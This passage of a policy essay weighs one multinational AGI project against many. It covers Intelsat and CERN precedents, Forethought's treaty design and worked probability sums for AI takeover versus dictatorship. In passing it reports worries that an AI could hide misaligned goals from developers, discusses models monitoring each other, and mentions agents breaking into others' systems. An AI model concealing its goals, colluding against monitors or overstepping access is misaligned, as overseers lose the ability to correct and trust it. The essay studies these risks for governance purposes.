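Members got much more than a minority vote. They could use the satellites, and they earned a share of the revenue. When bids for a contract were equally good, Intelsat was supposed to spread the work among member countries roughly in line with their quotas. Members could also use inventions from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties. The agreement excluded inventions related to rockets, which could also carry warheads, so the US was sharing a commercial technology while keeping the closely related military one to itself.

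#### How the American share fell

The interim agreement required members to negotiate a permanent one, which they hoped would be in force by the start of 1970. Intelsat had 67 members when the negotiating conference opened in February 1969, according to Comsat (1969). The talks took more than two years, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. It gave every member government an equal voice in an assembly and limited any one country to 40 percent of the votes on the board, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (2016). The US remained the most powerful member, but its share fell to roughly a quarter by the mid-1980s as other countries used the system more.

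The deadline helped, but there was no penalty for missing it. The old rules stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, so the US could have stalled longer than it did. The US also had a reason to compromise, because Intelsat was more valuable to Americans when more countries were connected to it.

Intelsat never had a complete monopoly. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Under the permanent agreement, members that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat about whether it would cause significant economic harm, but they could go ahead anyway. The US had a stronger means of control, its rockets. When France and West Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the US agreed only if they didn't use the satellites commercially. This helped persuade the Europeans to build their own rocket, Ariane.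 Pelton gives a friendlier explanation, that the Europeans hoped to sell launches to Intelsat. In 1984 the US itself decided to allow private competitors, and by 2001 Intelsat had become a private company.

The US can therefore gradually give up some control of a project it leads, at least when it needs its partners and the technology is mainly commercial. That is part of the appeal of Forethought's proposal for an AGI project modelled on Intelsat. But no member of Intelsat could have used the satellites to take over the world, so the US never had to decide whether to share that kind of power.

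### CERN

People who want governments to build AI together often call for a "CERN for AI". CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954, and it now has about 25 members. Together they pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year, divided roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Each member has one vote in the council, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the total, has the same vote as Slovakia. The council chooses the director-general, approves the budget and decides which big machines to build.

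CERN is good evidence that governments can share the cost of very expensive machines for seventy years without letting the biggest contributor run everything. It is much weaker evidence that they could run an exclusive AI project together. Under its founding convention, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results, so members don't have to argue about who may see a discovery, and a country that leaves can still read about it.

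CERN doesn't try to stop anyone else from doing particle physics. The US never became a full member, and until 2011 it ran a rival accelerator near Chicago that was also looking for the Higgs boson. This did CERN no harm beyond the risk of coming second. An exclusive AI project would have to shut down its rivals, keep its results secret, and decide which members could use them. CERN's members have equal votes, but they have never had to settle disputes like those.

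### What the cases have in common

The table separates the two attempts to share atomic energy, because the partners and the terms were so different.

| | Wartime bomb project | Atomic Development Authority | Intelsat | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the leader already have the technology?** | No, the partners were still developing it | Yes, the US had the bomb | Yes, the US had the best satellites | No member was far ahead |
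| **What did outsiders gain by joining?** | Knowledge, and promises that didn't last | An eventual end to the American monopoly | Service, revenue and contracts | Machines that none could easily afford alone |
| **Did anyone enforce exclusivity?** | The partners tried to through secrecy, but Soviet spies got through | Governments never adopted the plan | Partly, and less over time | Nobody tried |
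| **Did control widen?** | No, it narrowed in 1946 | Governments never adopted the plan | Yes | Members had equal votes from the start |

Control widened most in Intelsat, where the leader gained from every new member. It narrowed in the wartime bomb project once the US no longer needed Britain. Four cases are too few to prove that the leader's need for partners explains the difference, especially since the bomb was also far more dangerous than the satellites. But this explanation fits what the governments did, and it is a bad sign for AI. An American project could use its AI at home without foreign help, so its partners could hold it to its promises only while it needed their chips.

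The atomic cases are also the ones people cite most, perhaps too readily. Gibbons notes that writers have compared AI to at least fifty things, but the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. She thinks this comparison is useful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, while some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. The head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions.

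But Gibbons points out that the harm happens differently. A nuclear attack could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of one person's order, while a released model does its damage later, when other people misuse it. If several governments each held a key to a missile, that would control most of the danger. With an AI model, they would also have to agree on who could use it, for what, and how to prevent misuse.

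Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences, most of which make AI harder to share. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more weapons add little. AI has no obvious point like that, so a country that fell behind during an AI transition might have more to fear than the Soviet Union did in 1946. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in 1946, and that their interests were less directly opposed.

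The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would be especially hard to copy for AI. The Authority's inspectors could have treated any national uranium mine as a violation, but inspectors at a data centre would find the same chips whether the owner was training a superintelligence or running an online shop.

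## Could a project run by several governments meet both standards?

One way to adapt the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to AI would be to ban frontier training everywhere outside a joint project. Several proposals for a multilateral project start from such a ban. One proposal would create a single laboratory open to every country, and another would put the United States and eight allies in charge.

### One laboratory for the world

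Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member governments would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere else. They would order cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers, to block larger runs, and would check each other's enforcement. To keep the ban working as chips got cheaper, they would also register advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that refused to join.

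Hausenloy and colleagues thought governments would need no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use. But Google rents out computers and also trains its own frontier models, so it would have to police itself. The limit is also outdated, since anyone can already download models that exceed it, such as DeepSeek-R1.

The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to design equally capable ones that they could prove were safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger models, and if not, they would stop and wait for new ideas. This is a better answer than most to the worry that a monopolist wouldn't slow down, since the laboratory could advance only after proving its models safe. But the paper concedes that there is little evidence for such designs yet. A laboratory that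 waited ten years for a proof would have little to show the governments paying for it, and those governments might settle for less than a proof.

Security would be severe. The laboratory would have no internet connection and would monitor its scientists' private lives. Scientists could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the laboratory somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

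Even safety research could be dangerous to share. If the scientists found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, somebody else might use it to make the largest models far more capable. The laboratory would therefore vet its results before showing them to anyone outside, including researchers from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues would like many countries to join the ban but few people to take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then be paying for work they couldn't inspect, which would make it harder for them to hold the laboratory to account.

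In return, members would share the benefits. The laboratory would begin with AI for specific scientific problems, such as curing cancer, and sharing the resulting discoveries with one more country would cost almost nothing. If it later built safe general-purpose AI, members would also divide the profits. The girl in the Azerbaijani village would benefit if her government signed the treaty, but she would share the risk even if it refused.

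The paper sets aside whether governments would agree to the consortium and what laws they would need to enforce it. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would ban large training runs at home, and that these bans would lead to a treaty. They give no voting rule. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) presents the consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of AI, but that could mean a vote for every country or a veto for two of them. A working consortium would do very well by the survival standard because it would have no rivals. Nobody can yet judge it by the legitimacy standard because nobody knows who could authorize the laboratory to proceed.

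Later plans put a long halt before the joint laboratory. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti also helped to write, has three phases. Countries would first adopt measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions, including a joint laboratory, to keep rivalry from undermining those measures. People would lay the scientific foundations for very powerful AI under human control only in the last phase. This order would let governments find out whether they could enforce a ban before they exempted anyone from it.

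Scher and colleagues similarly make a globally monitored project one of the conditions for ending their proposed halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a joint project would reduce the danger only indirectly, by leaving more resources for safety research. The project would need cooperation that may be unprecedented, and if it succeeded, it could become very powerful compared with any one of its members.

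### Nine founders and a draft treaty

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) sets out the Intelsat-style plan in Forethought's series. The plan fills in most of what the consortium's designers left out, and it comes with a draft treaty. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

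The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make equipment or components that the chip industry depends on. Other countries and very large companies could buy in later as ordinary members. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to the chip industry, to improve the chances that China will join. Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses in the World Trade Organization.

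The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. In the summary of the plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty is looser. It would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 operations if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. The project could change the limit as methods improved.

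If the project approved several outside runs, it would no longer be the only project, strictly speaking. But it would still be the only one with AI that could speed up its own development, which is the ability Forethought worries about most. Allowing other large runs would let companies compete over useful products without starting the most dangerous kind of race.

### Who could outvote whom

Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have kept to the training limit and haven't attacked members. Ordinary members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could also buy shares, but only non-voting ones.

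Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52 percent of the vote. Major decisions would need two-thirds. These include which company to hire, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether a country is in good standing, and what limits to put on the AI's own rules, for example that it must not be loyal to one country or person. No major decision could pass without the United States, because all the other members together would have only 48 percent. But the United States would need another 14.7 points to pass one, and the other founders' 15 would be just enough.

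Together, the eight founders have only a third of a point more than they need, so any founder holding more than a third of a point could block a decision that no country outside the eight supported. The treaty doesn't divide the 15 points among the eight. If they split them by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 points, and the other seven could pass such a decision without it.

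All this assumes that the votes total 100, which they might not. Under the draft, influence over decisions is a benefit of membership, so non-members would apparently get no votes from the 10 percent for countries in good standing. Company shares carry no votes, and nobody can vote with shares that the project hasn't sold yet. If the total includes only votes that somebody can cast, the American position is much stronger.

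| How the project counts votes | American share | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Out of all 100 shares | 52% | 14.7 |
| Only shares with votes, when the project starts | 52 of 67, or 78% | None |
| Only shares with votes, after other countries buy all 23 points | 52 of 90, or 58% | 8 |

Under the second method, the United States could make even major decisions alone until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points, which might never happen if companies bought most of the points.

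The summary of the plan includes a second safeguard that would prevent this. A major decision would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) as well as two-thirds of the votes. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five other founders, however few shares they held. The draft treaty omits this condition. Negotiators for Canada or the Netherlands should insist on putting it back, because without it their countries' influence could depend on how many shares had been sold to companies.

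The list of major decisions leaves out some very important ones. Members would have to approve a general safety policy by a two-thirds vote, but within that policy the United States could decide when to start the next training run and whether to pause for a month. It is also unclear whether using a model for AI research inside the project, which could be its most dangerous use in an intelligence explosion, would count as deploying it.

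Forethought chose this division because the United States is more likely to join, and the project is less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy, if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions. But enforcing the treaty is itself a major decision, so if the United States broke the agreement, the other countries could not vote to punish it without American consent.

### Could the United States simply take over?

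Half the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the companies doing the work would probably be American. Forethought's plan therefore includes two physical safeguards. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

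Forethought suggests dividing the weights with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. In practice this would probably mean dividing the key that decrypts them. If the key were 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it, the project could draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give the countries the points where x is 1, 2 and 3, with heights of 10, 13 and 16. Any two countries could draw the line through their points and find the key, which is the line's height where x is 0. One country alone would learn nothing about the key, because a line through its point could have any height there. To require six countries out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

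Six of the other eight founders could also unlock the weights without the United States. Because half of the computing power is outside the country, they might then be able to run the model themselves. That possibility gives them more influence than their 15 percent of the votes alone.

The division protects stored weights better than weights in use. Chips have to use the decrypted weights to run a model, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy the weights. Special hardware could make this harder, but a government that held the machines would have plenty of time to try.

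Kill switches cover some of that gap, if they work before soldiers can disconnect them. But a founder could also use one by mistake. If each of nine founders had a 2 percent chance of doing so every year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a given year would be about 17 percent. Stopping by mistake is much less harmful than failing to stop a coup, but repeated shutdowns could use up the project's lead over China.

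MacAskill suspects the United States would reject the switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. But the United States would keep its chips even if all the other founders destroyed theirs. If founders owned chips in proportion to their shares, that would leave it with 78 percent of the original total.

A host government's decision can cut off users in other countries, as it did in the Netherlands in June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two Dutch members of parliament, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026), asked whether users had lost a frontier model because of a purely American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. Aerdts (2026), the responsible state secretary, answered yes and added that all users had lost access. As a founder of a joint project, the Netherlands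 would have a vote on deploying models, but American export law would still apply to a contractor in California unless Congress made an exception.

These safeguards would probably make a takeover slower and more obvious, and a president who expected to lose half the data centres might not attempt one. But like any outside check, they would weaken once the United States no longer needed its partners' chipmaking equipment.

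### Would it end the race?

The project would end most racing among its members, but not the race with China unless China joined or stopped on its own. Forethought acknowledges that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a UN-led project would be.

China could join, but only as an ordinary member. Even if it bought all 23 points, it would have well under the third of the votes needed to block a major decision alone. It could block one together with the other eight founders, which are mostly American allies. In the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would start as the only members of the executive council, and each would have a veto. Vetoes suit an agreement to stop, because nobody gets permission to train if the two countries deadlock. Two vetoes would make it much harder to run a project that has to build something and respond to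 emergencies.

If China stayed out, it could still be in good standing by keeping to the training limit. Otherwise, members would cut off all AI-related trade with it. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could do it serious damage by withholding chipmaking equipment and memory. But China has kept building models despite existing export controls, and a treaty written by American allies might persuade it to try harder.

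Chinese attitudes to advanced AI are mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but didn't call for slowing down. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A government that shares the fear of losing control of AI has a reason to negotiate, but it might not trust eight American allies to restrain the United States on its behalf.

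The larger training runs could give the project a longer lead. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a run ten times larger is worth about two years of progress in methods. A project that far ahead could pause without losing its lead, but it would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner. MacAskill accepts this because he would rather have AGI earlier under developers who can stop and start than later under developers who can't. He also expects AI systems to do most of the safety research, so he wants the extra time to come after those systems exist. This is reasonable if China doesn't match the larger runs and the project does pause.

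In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a plan that avoids the problem of who joins whose project. The United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and several companies in several countries would work towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade. China wouldn't have to trust an American project, but inspectors would have more developers to watch.

### Who is left out?

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or roughly 9 percent of the world. MacAskill calls the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States real influence.

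Non-members in good standing would get cheap access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a fair share of resources that become valuable because of AI, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also get 10 percent of the profits for free, half divided equally among countries and half by population. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion and every country outside the founding group qualified. The United States would receive about $1,500 per person, though Americans would have paid for their shares. India would receive about $7 per person, Azerbaijan $33 and Tuvalu roughly $27,000, because Tuvalu would divide its equal share among very few people.

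A free share is a better deal than most of the world gets from AI companies today, and it gives governments a reason not to steal the weights or build a rival. But it gives them no control over whether the project keeps its promises. Non-members have no votes, and a country that thought the project had broken a promise would have to complain to the members, who also decide which countries are in good standing. Its government couldn't easily refuse the deal either, because if AI came to run most of the economy, losing all AI-related trade would be close to losing trade altogether. Even countries in good standing would have to become members before they could buy the best chips.

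#### A coalition or a global democracy?

Forethought defends excluding most countries from governing the project. Its practical argument is that a global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. If other countries insisted on it, the United States might go ahead alone, and everyone else would have even less influence.

That is a strong argument for accepting a coalition when nothing better is available. But it does little to show that outsiders ought to accept the project's authority, because it relies on the American ability to walk away, and anyone with the power to coerce others could argue the same way.

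Another argument is that global voting would improve the long-term future less than people expect, because it would add relatively little moral diversity, and future generations, animals and any conscious AIs would still have no vote. But their exclusion does little to answer an Indian farmer's objection to having no say.

The most controversial argument is that a global vote might lead to dictatorship. Forethought cites a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 percent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 percent said so. The difference is large, but that is still almost a third of people in the likely member countries, and people who want a strong leader for their own country may be the least likely to want a foreign one.

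Forethought's better argument against dictatorship is that several governments would check each other. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a coalition is less likely to want it than a single leader chosen at random. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10 percent chance of having such ambitions. The chance that at least five of them do is less than one in a thousand, which would be excellent protection if they had equal votes. But the United States has 52 percent of the votes, so the American president alone controls ordinary decisions, and the chance that the controlling leader has such ambitions is again 10 percent. The coalition protects against this only on major decisions, and only if the rules really require other founders to agree.

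Excluding dictatorships is not in itself a fault by Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, since a dictatorship's consent can't make an institution legitimate. Leaving democracies such as India and Brazil out of the founding group is harder to defend. They could buy shares later, but they would have no part in writing the treaty and would never count under the founder rule.

If every country had one vote, Forethought points out, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Votes in proportion to population would be fairer today but might be easy to manipulate after AGI, because a country that could create conscious digital citizens by copying software could quickly multiply its votes. Forethought therefore prefers fixed weights, though it admits that these could become very unfair as real populations changed. As a compromise,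 members could base the weights on population in the year of signing and renegotiate them occasionally. The United States would still have only about 4 percent of the votes, so this doesn't solve the practical problem.

### An agreement that expires

Forethought's draft treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide when the project had reached AGI. The idea of a temporary agreement comes from Intelsat, whose later agreement gave the United States much less power than its interim one.

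A temporary agreement is easier to accept than a permanent one. People will probably know much more about how to govern superintelligence once they have seen some of it, and they may also have AI to help them think.

But five years is a long time after AGI. If the project reached AGI in 2030 and had superintelligence by 2031, the United States could have four years of overwhelming power before the deadline. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could also veto any new terms. The draft doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline. The United States could stall if the old rules continued, as Intelsat's did.

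The treaty would do more if it ended the project's authority to train stronger models on the agreed date unless members had approved new terms by then. That would give the United States a reason to negotiate, and if the talks failed, the project would stop instead of continuing under the old rules. The deadline would work only if the other founders could still enforce it, which again depends on who controls the switches, weights and chips.

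### Doubts, and what governments have done

MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but he says the details are almost certainly wrong and doesn't plan to develop the idea further. He worries that such an unusual arrangement might make bad decisions, become bureaucratic, or concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

He has also become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI doing AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. If so, a monopoly would do less for survival but would also be less dangerous, so his doubts weaken the case for going to so much trouble more than they show that the project would do harm. However, in 2026 companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other people's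 systems, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on commercial incentives.

He expects American leaders to join only if it suits them. Partners could offer money, talented staff and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment and build a rival project. He thinks these threats needn't be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. That makes the plan more feasible, but it also means the plan can't restrain the United States much.

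Some people want other countries to go ahead without the two largest powers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build frontier models and protect its members' independence. That would spread power more widely but add a developer to the race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues instead for an allied project led by the United States. It claims that other states would find a purely national project more threatening, and that a project answerable to several democracies would have fewer legitimacy problems.

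No government has publicly taken up either kind of project. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models and asked the UN's members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, but the United States, Britain, Japan, China, France and India did not. At least four of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal therefore want closer international supervision, but they asked for a regulator rather than a joint developer.

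The same day, President Trump told the UN that the United States would encourage the technology and not rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). In October his administration led 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, in endorsing the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on using AI for science. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the declaration is about giving researchers more computing power and trying new ways to fund their work. It offers to help other countries use advanced AI but gives them no vote on how American companies develop it.

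## How does the choice come out when the standards disagree?

A single project might make AI takeover less likely and dictatorship more likely. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each probability changes and how bad each outcome would be.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of AI takeover is 20 percent with many projects and 12 percent with one. If there is no takeover, the probability of permanent dictatorship is 5 percent with many projects and 20 percent with one. The dictatorship figures assume no takeover because no human could rule the world permanently after one.

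| Outcome | Many projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% | 12% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | 0.88 × 0.20 = 17.6% |
| Neither | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% | 0.88 × 0.80 = 70.4% |

The narrow survival standard favours one project by 88 percent to 80. The broad standard, which also counts dictatorship as a failure, favours many projects by 76 percent to 70.4.

A supporter of one project could try to change the second result by designing a project that was harder to capture. If d is the risk of dictatorship under one project, that project wins on the broad standard when

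0.88 × (1 − d) > 0.76

1 − d > 0.864

d < 0.136

So better safeguards would have to cut the risk from 20 percent to below about 13.6 percent. If they couldn't, the project would have to be much safer from AI takeover, with a takeover risk, a, below 5 percent so that 0.80 × (1 − a) exceeds 0.76.

### How bad would the dictatorship be?

The broad standard treats a permanent dictatorship as no better than an AI takeover. Someone who disagrees can give life under the dictatorship a value v, where 0 is as bad as a takeover and 1 is as good as a free future. One project then wins when

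0.704 + 0.176v > 0.76 + 0.04v

0.136v > 0.056

v > 0.41

Anyone who thinks the dictatorship would be at least half as good as freedom should therefore prefer one project in this example.

People disagree widely about v. Davidson said that preventing coups would be important even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, which corresponds to a v of 0.9. A reader replied that a coup might then be good news, since it could end the race that made AI takeover likely. But a coup might also make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters would have to rely on AI to seize power, and they could hardly ask many people to oversee it, because most people would oppose the plot.

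Davidson also thinks that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover, which would make v negative. One reason is that the struggle for power tends to reward ruthless people, as it often has in the past, though seizing power with AI might take more technical skill and less desire to dominate others.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a future under a few unelected people would not be good even if everyone were well off. He is therefore wary of safety measures that reduce competition between AI developers. His judgment of such a future rules out a v close to 1, but a future can be bad and still be worth more than 0.41.

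### What the sums leave out

These sums leave out how the project got its power. If legitimacy is a constraint, no set of probabilities can justify a project that nobody authorised, even if it cut the takeover risk to zero. The sums would then help only in choosing between authorised arrangements, which could include a single project.

If legitimacy is a value to be weighed, we can include it in the calculation. When v is 0.6, one project scores 81.0 and many projects score 78.4. Someone who would give up more than 2.6 points to avoid unauthorised rule should therefore prefer many projects, unless the single project had proper authority.

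If legitimacy is a means to survival, it changes the takeover risk. Suppose the 12 percent risk assumes that other countries tolerate the project, and that the risk is 30 percent if they race or sabotage it instead. If p is the probability that they resist, the overall risk is 12 + 18p percent, which exceeds the 20 percent risk of many projects when p is above about 0.44. One project would then be the worse choice even on the narrow standard, and a person who cared only about survival would have reason to seek other countries' consent.

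The example also includes only two ways to fail. Barak's best guess is that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, many smaller failures will add up to a "hot mess" with no single cause. Neither column would include those failures.

### Published estimates

The surveys cover AI in general and don't compare one project with many, so their results can't directly replace the four invented numbers. But they give some idea of which numbers are plausible.

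In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in work on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Most had chosen careers in reducing these risks, so they were probably more worried than other experts. The question also covered causes other than AI.

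The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a broader group in May and June. The median AI expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2 percent if it progressed slowly. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a tenth of the world's people dying within five years. That definition includes a plague that terrorists designed with AI but excludes an AI takeover that killed few people, so these forecasts are a poor estimate of takeover risk.

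Two forecasters give estimates of AI risk that depend on how people respond to it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent with a ten-year international slowdown and 75 percent if developers make almost no effort to prevent it (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the current race continues (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours interview, July 2026). Even if the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, he expects about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Both think a slowdown would help enormously, but their figures don't show that a monopoly would.

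Estimates of the chance of dictatorship are rarer. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming there is no AI takeover. The example's break-even value of 13.6 percent falls within that range. The estimate is for nearly the same quantity as the example, but it leaves out presidents and generals and doesn't assume a single project.

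If AI progresses rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Authoritarian governments can fall, so this forecast is evidence about how fragile democracies are, not an estimate of the chance of permanent dictatorship.

### Which beliefs change the answer?

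#### The risk of AI takeover

In the example, one project cuts the takeover risk by two fifths. Suppose it always does, whatever the risk is with many projects, and the dictatorship figures stay the same. If the risk with many projects is a, one project wins on the broad standard when

0.80 × (1 − 0.6a) > 0.95 × (1 − a)

a > 0.32

The summit's median is below that threshold and its mean is just above it, so even people who are very worried about AI could reasonably disagree.

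Much of the disagreement about takeover is over whether anyone would notice the danger in advance. Barak says that when current models misbehave, the failure is usually related to the task, such as following the letter of an instruction instead of its purpose. They don't generally pretend to do a task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. As long as that is true, developers can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will conspire. Barak admits that this could change, but expects warning signs if it does. Kokotajlo worries that a capable AI would understand that its goals were unwelcome and hide them until it no longer had to, so developers wouldn't learn of their mistake in time to correct it.

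Someone who thinks takeover risk is high need not favor a monopoly, though. Kokotajlo wants several companies in several countries to reach the same level, with their research open to outsiders. He argues that slow progress and openness reduce the risk of dictatorship as well as takeover, because they make it harder for a developer to gain an overwhelming lead or hide the values it puts into its AI. If such a plan had the example's 12 percent takeover risk and 5 percent dictatorship risk, it would score 88 percent on the narrow standard and 83.6 percent on the broad one, and the two standards would no longer conflict. But the plan would be hard to achieve, and his team puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

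#### The lead

If a national project had so short a lead over foreign rivals that it cut the takeover risk only from 20 to 18 percent, it would still win on the narrow standard, by 82 to 80. But it would lose on the broad one, by 76 to 65.6, because it would bring all of the extra dictatorship risk and very little extra safety.

A long lead would make the project safer from AI takeover, but it would also remove the rivals who could resist its leaders. A longer lead alone therefore can't improve both the 12 and the 20 percent figures.

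Experts disagree about how large leads in AI will be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* asked whether few or many actors would hold frontier AI in 2035. About 10 percent of the answers were near the middle of the scale, and the rest clustered towards the two ends.

#### Trust in the government

Raising the single project's dictatorship risk from 2 to 20 percent, the range the AI Futures Project gives for chief executives, lowers its score on the broad standard from 86 to 70 percent. That drop is large enough to decide the choice in the example, and the size of the risk would depend largely on the government in charge.

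Competence matters as well as honesty. In the online discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's note, one reader opposed an American project mainly because President Trump might appoint somebody who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. Such a project would also be bad at preventing a takeover. Even somebody who trusted the present government would have to consider who might win the next few elections.

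Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to slow down, and those went better on average. But in roughly two of them, a new American administration abandoned the limits and misaligned AI took over. In another, the AI was safe, but the American president became dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The exercises show that informed people can easily imagine both failures under the same agreement, but they aren't evidence of how often real governments would do these things, because the players decide what happens.

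#### Whether people could undo it

If outsiders' powers still worked once the project was strong, outsiders could stop some attempts at dictatorship, which would lower the single project's risk. They would have to stop about a third of the attempts that would otherwise succeed to lower that risk from 20 percent to 13.6 percent.

Kokotajlo wants an agreement that people can reverse without ending up worse off. If countries keep building data centres during a slowdown and the agreement then collapses, they might resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. He therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement breaks down.

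A government can merge several developers later but may be unable to split up a single project. This favours starting with several while people are still learning about the risks. But an AI takeover would also be irreversible, so waiting to merge them is sensible only if the danger of a takeover in the meantime is small.

### Does quality matter more than number?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that the difference between having one project and having several is much smaller than the difference between good and bad versions of either. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by people close to the government, or an accountable body with strong limits on its power. Several projects could operate under rules that prevent disasters, or under rules that waste time without preventing anything.

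The claim is plausible, and another set of invented numbers shows what it would mean. Each cell gives the risk of AI takeover, the risk of dictatorship if there is no takeover, and the resulting chance of avoiding both.

| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| **One project** | 8% and 5%, so 87% | 20% and 40%, so 48% |
| **Many projects** | 10% and 3%, so 87% | 35% and 10%, so 59% |

Running a single project well instead of badly adds 39 percentage points, and running many projects well instead of badly adds 29. If each arrangement has an even chance of being well run, the averages are 68 percent for one project and 73 percent for many, a difference of only 5 points.

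But this comparison somewhat understates how much the number of projects matters, because the gap between the best and worst versions of anything tends to be larger than the gap between two averages. A government can also decide how many projects to allow, but it can only hope that it and its successors will run them well.

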